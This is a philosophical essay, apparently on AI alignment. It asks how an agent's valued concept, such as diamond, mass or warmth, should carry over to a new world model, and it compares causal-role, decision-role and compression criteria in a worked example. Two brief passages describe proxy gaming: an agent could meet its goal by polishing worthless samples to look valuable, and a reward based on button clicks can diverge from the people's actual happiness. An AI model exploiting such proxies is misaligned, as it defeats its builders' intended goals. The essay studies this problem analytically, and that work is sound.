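Bisimulation puts each of the four stones in its own group, because the payments for a diamond and a ruby arrive at different times. Grouping by *Q*\* merges the diamond with the ruby, although one is carbon and the other is aluminium oxide. Grouping by best action also merges the pearl with them, so the only distinction left is between stones worth keeping and stones worth selling.

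An agent that merges states in this way can lose information it needs. If it treats diamonds and pearls as the same, it has no reason to choose a bag of diamonds over a bag of pearls, though each diamond is worth 3 points more. Li and his colleagues showed that an agent learning by trial and error can settle on a worse policy if it groups states only by their best action. A new option can also split a group. Rubies and diamonds were interchangeable in the decisions the agent had faced so far, but if a buyer offers 12 points for rubies, the agent should sell its rubies and keep its diamonds.

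Christopher Grimm and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to whole models. Let *v* be a function that gives each state a value, let *r* be the next reward, let *s*′ be the next state, and let γ be a number that discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of such functions, if they always agree about the expected value of

*r* + γ*v*(*s*′).

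Suppose the only function in the set counts diamonds and rubies as equally valuable. A model in which diamonds turn into rubies when the agent locks them in a safe is then equivalent to one in which they stay diamonds, because the mistake makes no difference to the agent's plans. If we add a function that counts only diamonds, the models are no longer equivalent. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models count as equivalent. If the sets include every policy and every function, a model has to get all the expected rewards and chances right.

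These methods start from a given list of states, and Aronowitz argues that in people the list itself can preserve values. She describes Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer believes it matters whether she eats meat and dairy together. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she ends up with a different meal than if she had asked "spicy or not?" A concept can therefore keep a place in someone's decisions after she has disowned the value behind it. Aronowitz thinks Masha still values something of her old life. If she doesn't, as the more ordinary view holds, then a concept's place in planning is poor evidence of what an agent values.

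### Why the agent could never be wrong

The agent cannot calculate *Q*\* until it has a reward for every state in its new model. To get those rewards, it needs to know which states contain the thing it valued, which is what the criterion was supposed to determine.

Using choices from before the change avoids this problem, but those choices cover only familiar cases, so they cannot show whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. Using choices from after the change makes the criterion circular, because they depend on whichever candidate the agent has already adopted. Suppose it adopted cubic zirconia, an artificial stone that looks like diamond. It now hunts for zirconia, guards it and gives up other things to get it, as it once did with diamond. By the criterion, zirconia is the old concept and the agent has made no mistake. The same would be true if it had adopted glass, or pictures of diamonds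 on its webcam, so the criterion cannot be used to detect that the agent has mistaken a substitute for the real thing.

Sinhababu raises a similar worry about causal theories of moral words. In the example, an educated person sees politicians win power by proudly expressing sexist and racist views, and fears that such views will shape the use of "right" in the long run. Sinhababu expects readers to deny that this would make racism right, but a theory on which the word refers to whatever regulates its use implies that it would.

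Someone who identifies moral concepts by their role can avoid this result. The future society uses "right" to guide its choices, as we do, so it has our concept but applies it to the wrong acts. This answer works because the role fixes only the question both societies are asking and leaves open which acts are right. An agent that valued diamond would need more, because it would know that it was still asking which stones to collect but could not use the criterion to identify them.

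Fodor's theory of mental symbols offers one way to allow for mistakes. A symbol can mean "cow" even if a sheep sometimes triggers it, as long as sheep trigger it only because cows do. If cows stopped triggering the symbol, sheep would stop too, but cows would still trigger it if sheep didn't. Similarly, an agent may pick up zirconia only because it looks like diamond. If diamonds had no effect on the agent, zirconia would have none either, so the agent's choices really depend on diamond. This seems right for an agent fooled in a jewellery shop. It does not help once the agent has rewritten its utility function to count zirconium atoms, because its interest in zirconia no longer depends on any response to diamond.

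### What the agent would choose if it knew more

Another repair is to consider only the choices the agent would make if it knew all the relevant facts. An agent that had mistaken zirconia for diamond would put the stone down when it learned the truth, so zirconia fails the test.

The repair depends on the agent already having a standard to apply to the facts. An agent told that a stone consists of carbon-14 and is radioactive will still not know whether to pick it up until it knows whether the stone is what it valued. More information does often lead people to a choice, but for a word like "diamond" or "water" this is because they defer to the nature of the stuff. The samples then determine the result of the repaired criterion, and people's choices only reflect that result.

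More information might also change what an agent values without revealing what it valued before. Merli faces this problem when he appeals to idealised moralists. He assumes that their inquiry does not change what their words mean, but admits that someone could interpret a radical change of view as a change of meaning. Full information does not guarantee a single result either. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that their two communities would reach different moral theories even after ideal reflection. If two copies of an agent started with the same concept but could reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they learned things, neither copy's informed choices would show what that concept had been.

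Another possible criterion is what the builders intended when they set the goal. Suppose they pointed to a diamond. The agent should reject zirconia if they meant "whatever this is made of" and accept it if they meant "whatever looks like this". The agent can make mistakes by this criterion, since it can depart from what the builders intended. But intentions leave the same questions open as the familiar cases do, because builders who had never heard of neutrons had no intentions about isotopes.

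### Keeping a concept's function

Philosophers who practice conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts, have to answer Strawson's charge that a revised concept changes the subject. One answer, which Michael Prinzing defended in 2018, is that a concept keeps its topic by keeping its function. For example, many countries have extended marriage to same-sex couples, but people still use the concept to assign the same rights and duties, so it is natural to say that the law has changed who can marry but not what the word is about. Sally Haslanger recommends asking what purpose a concept serves, or should serve, before deciding how to define it, and Amie Thomasson also treats function as a guide to how a concept should change.

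A function is broader than a decision role because it includes the reason for having the concept, so an agent can get things wrong. If people have a concept of poison to avoid being harmed, a revision that left out arsenic would fail even if everyone's choices came to depend on the revised concept.

Herman Cappelen objects that many concepts seem to have only a trivial function. The function of "salmon" may be just to pick out salmon, in which case we must decide whether a revised concept still picks out salmon before we can tell whether it has kept its function. Another difficulty is that different things can serve the same purpose. Factories use diamond to cut hard materials, but for steel they often use cubic boron nitride, which is almost as hard and does not react with hot iron. A factory could replace all its diamond tools this way without anyone concluding that cubic boron nitride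 is a kind of diamond.

A concept may also have a function that nobody should preserve. Sinhababu makes this objection to an account that Dowell takes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. On this account, a concept refers to whatever it varied with while serving the function that explains why it has lasted. The concept of wrongness might have lasted because it helped the powerful condemn people who resisted them, in which case the account would imply that resisting oppression is wrong.

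For an artificial agent, we must also decide whose purpose counts. Builders who wanted diamond only for cutting steel might welcome their agent's switch to boron nitride, but builders who wanted it for engagement rings would not. Both could have given the agent the same utility function, so we may not be able to tell from its past choices which kind of builders it had.

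## A worked case in which the criteria disagree

The examples so far have tested the four criteria on different concepts. The following constructed example applies all four to the same one.

An agent collects samples of a material. Its old model contains two kinds, *k*₁ (the valued stuff) and *k*₀ (everything else). Every *k*₁ sample it has collected was glossy and bonded to a test plate, while every *k*₀ sample was dull and did not bond. In the old model, slow cooling produces *k*₁ and, separately, the gloss. Being *k*₁ makes a sample bond but does not make it glossy. The agent then adopts a new model with five equally common kinds.

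| Kind | Met under the old model? | Look | Bonds? | Does the informed agent collect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k*₀ | Yes | Dull | No | No |
| *k*₁ | Yes | Glossy | Yes | Yes |
| *k*₂ | No | Dull | Yes | No |
| *k*₃ | No | Glossy | No | No |
| *k*₄ | No | Dull | No | Yes |

The same-extension criterion requires a candidate to include *k*₁ and exclude *k*₀. Eight candidates pass, by the counting argument, because each of the three novel kinds can be either included or excluded. Each of the other criteria favours a different one of the eight: the bonding kinds (*k*₁ and *k*₂), the glossy kinds (*k*₁ and *k*₃) or the collected kinds (*k*₁ and *k*₄).

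### Effects and choices

Under the same-causal-role criterion, *k*₁ in the old model corresponds to the bonding kinds in the new one, *k*₁ and *k*₂ together. In the old model a sample bonded if and only if it was *k*₁, and in the new model it bonds if and only if it is *k*₁ or *k*₂. Gloss does not count because it was never an effect of being *k*₁. Even under the old model, nobody would have expected polishing a *k*₀ sample to make it bond.

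*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) formalises this reasoning. In its main example, a hidden factor puts vertical bars in an image and also makes an observer more likely to behave in a certain way. Horizontal bars themselves make the behaviour more likely. Both kinds of bar predict the behaviour equally well, but adding a vertical bar to an image has no effect on the behaviour. The paper therefore groups two images together if showing either would make the behaviour equally likely. It also proves that, apart from rare coincidences, images that predict the behaviour equally well have the same effect on it, so an experimenter needs to test only one image from each predictive group.

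A sample's look is like the vertical bars. Under the new model, half of glossy samples bond and a third of dull ones do, so look still weakly predicts bonding. But if the agent polished or dulled samples at random, two-fifths of each group would bond.

This verdict assumes that bonding has to occur whenever the concept applies and only then. If bonding only had to occur whenever the concept applies, *k*₁ alone would also pass. The verdict also leaves out causes. In the old model, *k*₁ came from slow cooling, but the table does not show how *k*₂ forms. If *k*₂ formed only by fast cooling, it would have the right effect but the wrong cause, and no candidate would fit the old role exactly.

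By the same-decision-role criterion, the match is the kinds that the informed agent collects, which are only *k*₁ and *k*₄. Neither look nor bonding can explain these choices, since *k*₀ and *k*₄ are alike in both and the agent leaves *k*₀. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a theorem by Li, Walsh and Littman that any grouping of states that preserves the rewards and the chances of moving between groups also preserves the best action. An agent that has reason to collect *k*₁ but not *k*₂ must therefore expect some difference in rewards or consequences between them. The two criteria disagree here only because the comparison of causal roles leaves out that difference. If the old model had included it among the effects of being *k*₁, the causal-role criterion would have rejected *k*₂ as well.

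The verdict also assumes that the agent has some reason for collecting *k*₄ other than having already adopted the collected kinds as its concept. Otherwise the test would be circular. The verdict considers only whether the agent collects a sample, not how much the sample is worth. One of the rules that Li and his colleagues compared requires two states to have the same best action and the same value. If a *k*₄ sample were worth less than a *k*₁ sample, that rule would separate them. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, describes a grid world in which such a distinction matters. An agent that preserved only the best action ignored its vertical position and planned badly in a new world, while one that also preserved the action's value planned as well as possible.

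### Counting the bits

For the same-compression criterion, suppose the agent has six accurate yes-or-no readings of each sample. Five show how the sample looks, such as photographs from different angles, and one is a bonding test. To describe a sample, the agent first records whether the concept applies. It then records each reading separately, using one code if the concept applies and another if it doesn't.

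Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains that if outcomes follow known probabilities, the code with the shortest average length uses −log₂ *p* bits for an outcome of probability *p*. A reading that is positive with probability *p* therefore takes an average of

*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This is its entropy. Fractions of a bit make sense because the agent can encode many samples together, and rounding then adds at most one bit to the whole message. The calculation needs three values: *h*(2/5) = 0.971, *h*(1/3) = 0.918 and *h*(1/2) = 1.

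- **No concept.** Two of the five kinds are glossy and two of the five bond, so every reading takes 0.971 bits. The total is 6 × 0.971 = 5.83 bits per sample.
- **Glossy kinds.** Recording whether the concept applies takes 0.971 bits, and the five readings of look then take nothing. One of the two glossy kinds bonds, as does one of the three dull kinds, so the bonding test takes (2/5 × 1) + (3/5 × 0.918) = 0.951 bits. The total is 0.971 + 0.951 = 1.92.
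- **Bonding kinds.** The bonding test now takes nothing. One of the two bonding kinds is glossy, as is one of the three others, so each reading of look takes 0.951 bits. The total is 0.971 + (5 × 0.951) = 5.73.
- **Collected kinds.** One of the two collected kinds is glossy and one bonds, and the same is true of the three others, so all six readings take 0.951 bits. The total is 0.971 + (6 × 0.951) = 6.68.

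The glossy kinds therefore compress the record best. One can check their figure without using any concept. The six readings can occur in only four combinations: glossy and bonding, glossy and not bonding, and dull and bonding, each with probability 1/5, and dull and not bonding, with probability 2/5. The entropy of these combinations is (3/5 × log₂ 5) + (2/5 × log₂ 5/2) = 1.92 bits. No code can have a shorter average length than this, so none of the eight candidates can do better than the glossy kinds.

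The same argument works if some kinds are more common than others. With only one bonding test per sample, recording the look and then the test result always takes exactly the entropy of the combinations. Assuming that all five kinds are equally common therefore affects the figures but not which candidate ranks first.

The collected kinds do worse than no concept, because recording whether a sample belongs to them takes 0.971 bits but shortens each reading by only 0.02 bits, or 0.12 bits in total. Some of the extra bits encode information that the readings do not contain, since *k*₀ and *k*₄ give identical readings.

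These figures leave out the bits needed to describe the code itself, which depend on the language of the description. In a large record, these extra bits would not change which candidate comes first. The glossy kinds save 3.80 bits per sample compared with the bonding kinds, so even if their code took 1,000 more bits to describe, they would make up the difference after about 263 samples. The bonding kinds save only 0.10 bits per sample compared with no concept. If their code took an extra 50 bits to describe, the concept would not shorten the total description until the agent had recorded about 500 samples.

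The calculation also treats the candidate that compresses best as the match. Comparing the information that two concepts carry would be a finer test, but it would not help here. All eight candidates carry the same information about the familiar samples, and it is not settled how the old concept applies to the novel ones.

### Changing the readings

The result depends on how many readings of each property the record contains. The next table gives the bits per sample for all eight candidates under three sets of readings.

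| Candidate | Five of look, one of bonding | Three of each | One of look, five of bonding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*₁ alone | 4.62 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| *k*₁, *k*₂ (bonding) | 5.73 | 3.82 | 1.92 |
| *k*₁, *k*₃ (glossy) | 1.92 | 3.82 | 5.73 |
| *k*₁, *k*₄ (collected) | 6.68 | 6.68 | 6.68 |
| *k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃ | 4.28 | 4.28 | 4.28 |
| *k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₄ | 6.28 | 5.48 | 4.68 |
| *k*₁, *k*₃, *k*₄ | 4.68 | 5.48 | 6.28 |
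| *k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃, *k*₄ | 5.52 | 5.52 | 5.52 |

When the record has five readings of bonding and one of look, the bonding kinds compress it best, so compression agrees with causal role. When it has three of each, the bonding and glossy kinds tie. The samples and their causal structure are the same in all three columns, so an agent could change which kinds compress best just by taking more photographs.

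The subject of the inquiry could determine what to measure only if whoever chose the readings for this agent already knew whether its goal concerned look or bonding. *Reward splintering for AI design* similarly ties the importance of a category to the subject, noting that nationality matters more than eye colour for understanding history, but less in genetics.

The tie also depends on allowing the agent only one concept. The method in Ver Steeg and Galstyan's (2014) *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* can find several concepts, each for its own group of observables. It measures how much a group's members have in common by their total correlation, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. The six readings here have a total correlation of 5.83 − 1.92 = 3.90 bits, and the glossy kinds account for all of it. With three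 readings of each property, an agent could keep one concept for look and another for bonding. Recording both would take 1.94 bits per sample instead of 3.82. The agent would not have to choose between them to compress its record, though it would still have to decide which one it valued.

This method cannot give a separate concept to a property measured only once in the record, because a single reading has a total correlation of zero. Ver Steeg and Galstyan tested their method on about 10,000 people's answers to a personality questionnaire with fifty statements. It sorted the statements into five groups that exactly matched the five traits the designers meant to measure. If the designers had included only one statement about some trait, the method could not have found a separate group for it.

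### Look as a natural latent

The theorems on natural latents are also sensitive to the choice of readings. Look is a natural latent over the five readings of look, because each reading reveals it and none of them can vary once it is known. Given look, all six readings are still independent of one another, but look fails the redundancy condition because the bonding test does not reveal it. Someone who knows only the result of that test still lacks 0.95 of the 0.97 bits needed to specify the look.

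Look would pass under a looser condition. *Natural Latents* describes the bias of a die as approximately redundant over 1,000 rolls because any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate. Similarly, any five of the six readings include at least four of look, so they reveal it exactly. Look is also a natural latent over the whole record if the readings are grouped into two observables, one with three readings of look and the other with the remaining two and the bonding test.

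Look is still guaranteed a counterpart in the new model, even though it fails over the six separate readings. A model that accounts for every connection among the six readings also accounts for those among the five readings of look, so it must determine the look. Bonding has no such guarantee, because a model could use look as its only latent variable, treat the result of the bonding test as partly random, and still account for every connection in the record. The guarantee would cover bonding instead if there were five readings of bonding and one of look. With three of each, it would cover both, and we could not use the theorems to choose between them.

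### When the criteria agree

The example does not show that any criterion is better than the others, because its details were chosen to make them disagree. If the record contained five readings of bonding and the informed agent collected *k*₂ instead of *k*₄, the bonding kinds would be the match by causal role, compression and decision role, and they would still pass the test of extension.

The disagreement would also make no practical difference if the agent never met *k*₂, *k*₃ or *k*₄. If it met only *k*₀ and *k*₁, and they were equally common, each sample would take six bits to describe without a concept and one bit with any of the eight candidates. The agent would collect the same samples whichever candidate it adopted.

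*Reward splintering for AI design* describes a similar situation, in which an AI receives a reward when people click a button to report that they are happy with an interaction. If the people who click are almost always the people who smile, maximizing clicks also maximizes smiles, and vice versa, so the AI doesn't have to choose between them. Clicks and smiles no longer match when a smiling person leaves without clicking or a bored one clicks at random.

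If the collecting agent adopted the glossy kinds as its concept, it could meet its goal by polishing *k*₀ samples, which would then look like *k*₁ but still not bond. The choice of candidate therefore makes no difference only if the agent neither finds nor makes such samples.

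## Borderline cases: when one old concept becomes several

Real discoveries can split a concept as thoroughly as the constructed example did, leaving two or more candidates in the new model for one concept in the old. After discovering isotopes, chemists argued for years about what should count as an element.

### Carbon and its isotopes

Nineteenth-century chemists could tell elements apart by comparing how samples reacted or by comparing atomic weights. John Dalton had held that all atoms of an element are identical. Dmitri Mendeleev, who drew up the periodic table, thought that atomic weight was what an element kept when it entered a compound and what determined the compound's behaviour. In the 1910s, Frederick Soddy and others found atoms that reacted alike but had different weights, which Soddy called isotopes. Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, points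 out that the atomic weight of about 35.5 that chemists had measured for chlorine is an average over a mixture of 76 per cent chlorine-35 and 24 per cent chlorine-37, and that no single atom has that weight.

An element could now be all the atoms of one weight or all the atoms that react in the same way. Scerri's *What is an element, and how is it defined* describes how some chemists feared that the periodic table would not survive, while others tried to enlarge it to make room for the isotopes. In 1916 Friedrich Paneth argued for defining elements by nuclear charge, the number of protons, because isotopes undergo the same reactions. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) took this view in 1923. In the 1930s Ida Noddack objected that electrolysis can separate ordinary hydrogen from deuterium, which has an extra neutron, so the two are not chemically identical. She proposed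 a system of about 260 elements, one for each isotope. *What is a chemical element?* (2017) also argues that different isotopes belong to different elements.

The philosopher Joseph LaPorte thinks chemists decided what element names would cover, rather than discovering what they had always covered. He imagines scientists who leave Earth before anyone knows about isotopes and land on a planet whose rivers and lakes contain heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen. Fish from Earth soon die in it, so the travellers conclude that it is not water. Meanwhile, chemists on Earth discover isotopes and count heavy water as water. According to LaPorte, the travellers made no mistake, because the earlier use of "water" had not settled whether the word covered heavy water.

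Hendry replies that hydrogen is "a monster, not a paradigm". Deuterium is twice as heavy as ordinary hydrogen, and heavy water slows various metabolic processes by a factor of six or seven. An extra neutron makes much less difference to a heavier atom, and reactions with chlorine-37 are only about 1 per cent slower than reactions with chlorine-35. Hendry recognises that this shows only that IUPAC made the natural choice. To show that there was something to discover, he considers how Antoine Lavoisier used the names of elements in the 1780s:

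1. Lavoisier's methods of preparing hydrogen collected atoms with one proton, whatever their weight. Nearly all of them were ordinary hydrogen, but only because of the materials he started with.
2. He used element names for substances that survive chemical reactions and whose presence explains how their compounds behave.
3. Among the properties that survive chemical reactions, nuclear charge has by far the greatest effect on how a substance behaves.
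4. His intentions, together with the laws of nature, therefore picked out nuclear charge, although he knew nothing about it.

*On the continuity of reference of the elements* (2006) objects that Hendry's case for oxygen does not extend to all elements. It also denies that scientists' intentions help with the qua problem, which is how to determine which feature of the samples a name picks out. This denial seems too strong, since an intention to explain chemical reactions does rule out some features, such as the place a sample came from. But Hendry's argument works only for speakers who have that intention. Someone who kept fish, for example, would have good reason not to count heavy water as water. Hendry allows for such cases by accepting that an element name may have had no definite extension when people used it without a chemist's intentions.

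Whether carbon-14 counts for the diamond agent therefore depends on where the agent got its concept of diamond. Its builders knew chemistry and defined diamond by carbon atoms and their bonds. If they used "carbon" as chemists do, Hendry's argument applies, and a carbon-14 diamond is a diamond. Carbon-14 is only about 17 per cent heavier than carbon-12, a much smaller difference than that between deuterium and ordinary hydrogen. But if the agent had instead learned its concept from a tray of stones marked "diamond", without any chemistry, there would be no intention to follow chemists' usage, and LaPorte's description would seem more accurate.

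Nuclear charge survives chemical reactions but not radioactive decay. After about 5,730 years, half the carbon-14 in a stone will have turned into nitrogen. An agent that wants its diamonds to last should therefore prefer carbon-12, but that doesn't rule out counting the carbon-14 stone as diamond today.

### Newtonian mass

For carbon, one candidate contains the other: atoms with six protons include atoms with six protons and six or seven neutrons. The two relativistic counterparts of Newton's mass differ in another way, because they assign different numbers to the same body. If *m* is a body's rest mass, *v* its speed and *c* the speed of light, its relativistic mass is

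*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that nothing determines whether Newtonians were talking about relativistic mass or rest mass. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) summarises his view as holding that their word "mass" partially refers to both. This is because each quantity satisfies some of Newton's laws at high speeds and breaks others.

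| Newtonian law | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body has the same mass for every observer | Yes | No |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | No | Yes |
| A collision does not change the total of the masses | No | Yes |
| Force is mass times acceleration | No | Only if the force is at right angles to the motion |

Suppose two lumps of clay, each with a rest mass of 4 kilograms, fly towards each other at 60 per cent of the speed of light. The square root in the formula is then 0.8, so each lump has a relativistic mass of 5 kilograms. They collide, stick together and stop, and no energy escapes. The combined lump has a mass of 10 kilograms on either definition, since it is at rest. The total relativistic mass was also 10 kilograms before the collision, but the rest masses added up to only 8. However, an observer travelling alongside one of the lumps before the collision would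 give it a relativistic mass of 4 kilograms instead of 5, while all observers would agree on its rest mass.

Rest mass and relativistic mass are therefore both near-realisers of Newton's theory, and counting how many of its laws each satisfies will not decide between them, because the count depends on how one divides the theory into laws. Field counts an old sentence as true if it is true of both quantities and false if it is false of both. Suppose an agent wants as much mass as possible in a laboratory that contains lumps of clay. "Bringing in another lump increases the mass" is true on both readings, so the agent should bring in more clay. "Speeding up the lumps increases their mass" is true of relativistic mass but false of rest mass, so under Field's rule it is neither true nor false. The agent could raise the total relativistic mass by a quarter by building an accelerator that brought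 the lumps to 60 per cent of light speed, but it could not determine from Field's rule whether doing so would serve its goal.

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that Newton's "mass" refers to rest mass alone. Rest mass breaks the law of momentum if we measure velocity in the ordinary way, but it obeys the law if we divide the distance a lump travels by the time on a clock that travels with it. A moving clock runs slow, so a lump that covers 0.6 light-seconds in each second of laboratory time covers 0.75 in each second of its own time. Rest mass times this velocity is 4 × 0.75 = 3, the same momentum as relativistic mass times ordinary velocity, 5 × 0.6 = 3. But "velocity" then splits into two concepts, because Newton recognised only one kind of time, and rest mass still breaks the law about collisions.

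Andrés Rivadulla defends the same conclusion with a different argument. He argues that in special relativity, an object's mass is a characteristic property with the same value in every frame of reference, so the word "mass" kept its reference. Physicists today usually mean rest mass by "mass", but they may have chosen this usage for convenience, as IUPAC may have chosen nuclear charge. A later choice is weak evidence of what earlier speakers meant.

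In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives mass as an example of a concept with only one real successor. He adds that physics may look tidier than it was, because people could have discarded other successors along the way. Relativistic mass seems to be one of these. An agent that learned relativity from a modern textbook might never notice that it could have chosen a different successor.

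### The heat of chilies and fires

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes hypothetical people who value warmth for its own sake and have always counted the heat of both fireplaces and chili peppers as warmth. They then learn that the fire's heat is the disordered motion of particles, while the pepper's heat comes from capsaicin, a compound that acts on a nerve receptor that also responds to high temperatures. A refrigerated chili is still hot in this second sense, but it will not melt ice.

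These people can keep everything they used to value by saying that there are two kinds of valuable warm thing. This works because fires and peppers are separate objects, and one can want more of each. Combining the two kinds of mass would be harder, since the laboratory agent would have to decide how much relativistic mass was worth a kilogram of rest mass. Valuing both kinds of warmth also has a drawback, because anyone who wanted a warmer world could make progress by growing chilies in a cold one. Arbital accepts that people might reasonably change how they feel about one kind of heat after the discovery.

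Fires and peppers cause the same sensation through the receptor, so "warmth" could also have meant that sensation all along, or whatever produces it. Armstrong makes a similar point about "It feels hot today", which has one descendant in physics, where temperature is defined by how energy changes with entropy, and another in the science of sensation. The two usually agree on a summer's day, but they disagree about a person with a fever who shivers in a warm room.

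Comparing causes and effects favours identifying the old concept with the motion of particles, if the old concept included melting ice and boiling water. Past judgements favour keeping the peppers in the concept. The concept's place in decisions would favour the sensation if the people in Arbital's story valued warmth because it felt pleasant, but Arbital supposes that they want the outside world to be warm even when nobody feels it.

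### Whether the old concept already had an answer

Participants in these disputes assume that the old concept either covered the new case or did not. In 1945, Friedrich Waismann denied that it must do either. He imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, but gave off a new kind of radiation. Nothing in the earlier use of "gold" settles whether this is gold, because nobody had thought of the possibility. Waismann called this feature of concepts open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because its ordinary use already leaves us unsure about some piles of sand, and a rule about the number of grains would remove the doubt. We may have no doubts about the ordinary use of "gold", but no rule could cover every discovery that might raise them.

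A carbon-14 diamond closely resembles Waismann's gold example, and open texture describes the position of builders who had never heard of neutrons. Waismann shows that a definition may leave a case open, but what the speakers were trying to do might still settle it. Hendry tries to settle a case this way in his account of Lavoisier.

In an example from Mark Wilson (1982), the people of an isolated island have a word that we would translate as "bird", and they have never seen an aeroplane. When a plane flies over and lands, they call it a great silver bird and think they are using the word as they always have. Suppose instead that the plane had crashed unseen, and they had found it months later with its crew living inside. They would have called it a great silver house, and would have denied that it was a bird even after learning that such things can fly. They would again have thought they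 were using the word as before. Their habits and purposes are the same in both stories until the plane arrives, so it is hard to find anything in them that determines whether their word already applied to planes.

The diamond agent could be in the islanders' position. One copy might first encounter a carbon-14 diamond among other stones in a jeweller's window and add it to the collection, while another might first encounter one sealed inside a battery that runs on its radiation and classify it as fuel. If each copy then treats its own decision as a precedent, they will keep disagreeing about which stones to collect, although they began with the same concept. Copies that had the builders' chemistry would be less likely to disagree in this way, because they could ignore the circumstances and count protons.

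Open texture concerns one word at a time, but Kuhn argues in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that scientific words usually change in groups. Students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together, from examples and from laws that use several of the words at once, rather than from separate definitions. Some students might learn "mass" from Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and then find out by observation that bodies attract each other in proportion to their masses. Others might learn "mass" from the law of gravity and find out the second law by observation. Both groups apply the word to the same things and accept the same laws, so nobody notices the difference.

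Suppose the Moon's orbit does not quite match the theory. The students who learned "mass" from the second law can consider changing the law of gravity, but to them, giving up the second law would mean no longer talking about mass. The reverse is true for the other students. If both laws have to go, the old vocabulary cannot describe the result, and physicists need a new one. Kuhn thinks this happened with Einstein. Some of the new equations look like revised versions of Newton's, but their symbols apply to the world differently.

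On Kuhn's view, matching one concept at a time may therefore be a mistake. The calculation with moving clocks supports him, since it gave "mass" a single counterpart only by giving "velocity" a new one. Water is another example. In 1750, he says, being liquid was essential to water, and chemists distinguished liquids, solids and gases much as we distinguish substances. When they later put ice, water and steam in one category, they had to reclassify almost everything else. If an agent took over the goal "store water" from a chemist of 1750 and replaced "water" with "H₂O", ice would also count.

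Kuhn thinks we can still understand the old concept, because a historian can learn the older vocabulary and use it correctly, although some of its sentences have no translation into ours. An agent that kept its old model could do the same, but the old vocabulary would not help it classify things that only the new one can describe. Kuhn also makes an exception for words like "gold", which name common, easily recognised substances and have kept nearly the same application for centuries. "Diamond" seems to be one of these words, so Kuhn's argument is less of a problem for the diamond agent than for an agent that values mass.

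Brad Wray argues that isotopes brought about a change of the kind Kuhn describes. Scerri replies that Kuhn's criteria do not fit this case, though they may fit the change from Ptolemy's astronomy to that of Copernicus. Scerri also thinks that Kuhn, by focusing on vocabulary, puts too much weight on the sense of words and too little on what they refer to. This seems right for carbon. Nearly every sample that chemists called carbon before 1923 still counted as carbon afterwards, although the explanation of why had changed.

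### Small changes that add up

An agent may replace its model many times, and a test that works for one replacement can fail over a series. Suppose the agent's theory of a valued concept consists of ten sentences, and it accepts any candidate that makes at least nine of them true. After each change, it drops the false sentence and adds a new one it has learned about the candidate. Each version of the theory then shares nine sentences with the one before. After ten changes, the theory may contain none of the original sentences, and the concept may apply to quite different things.

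This happens because being similar enough is not transitive. Hendry describes the same problem with molecules. Their shapes depend on distances and angles that vary continuously, so one molecule can be similar to a second, and the second to a third, without the first being similar to the third. This rarely troubles chemists, because the molecules of a stable substance cluster around a low-energy shape, and chemists can ask which cluster a molecule belongs to. An agent's concepts could avoid the problem in the same way if its models contained only a few widely separated candidates. If another candidate were always close by, nothing would stop the drift.

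A series of steps can also hide a tie between two candidate concepts. In an example Armstrong uses, an agent learns to collect objects in a place where every red thing is a cube and every blue thing is an egg. At first it records only colour, so its goal is to collect red things. When it moves somewhere with red eggs and blue cubes, it still records only colour, so its only way to continue is to collect red things. By the time it records shape too, its goal is plainly about colour, and again it sees no alternative. Yet if it had gone back to its original examples with its final model, it would have found that "red" and "cube" fit them equally well. An agent that had started by recording shape would have ended up collecting cubes.

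Armstrong's remedy is to compare each new model directly with the original examples as well as with the model before it. This would expose the tie between red things and cubes. It would also stop the drift in the theory of ten sentences, because the second change would leave only eight of the original sentences true, and the candidate would fail. The agent has to keep its original examples in a form that later models can read, such as raw camera images, because a list of only their colours would omit their shapes.

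This protection also blocks changes that people later regard as improvements. Armstrong's favourite example is the argument that led from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He admits that the result may contradict what the sentence's writers intended, but he counts it as a successful extension of their idea. Most people today would agree, though people at the end of a series of changes usually judge it by the values they hold by then. According to Arbital's discussion of which moral theories to preserve, the ancient Greeks might have been horrified at how little later generations would think of a glorious death in battle. Someone who wanted to allow the first change and prevent the second would need a reason that did not depend on the values people hold after both.

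### Passing the old value on to the parts

If the old concept sometimes leaves a question open, an agent needs a way to act when candidates tie. Arbital proposes a default rule, which it calls rescuing the utility function: when X turns out to consist of Y, the agent should feel about Y as it felt about X. Under this rule, people who valued warmth should go on valuing it after they learn that it consists of moving particles, even if they don't care about moving particles. Arbital presents the rule as a recommendation about values, and it regards the opposite reaction, that there is really no such thing as heat, as a value judgement too. Physics shows only that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe. On Arbital's view, the heat is still there in the warm water, and someone who says otherwise is judging that only basic heat could be worth caring about.

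Arbital compares three agents to show what kind of argument the rule needs. The first has feelings about warmth and a new theory of physics, but has not worked out how they fit together. The second has erased every feeling about warmth and does not want them back. The third values the disordered motion of particles as people used to value warmth. The second and third agents are both perfectly coherent, and neither has any reason to become the other, so the first agent cannot choose between them just by wanting to be coherent. Arbital instead appeals to the first agent's existing intuitions, expecting that the agent will find the loss of every value unattractive.

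This argument is persuasive to a person, but it may not apply to a machine. An agent whose code assigns zero to every universe without basic carbon is already like the agent that has erased its feelings, because it has no leftover intuitions to appeal to. Builders who want their agent to follow the rule therefore have to build it in before the discovery.

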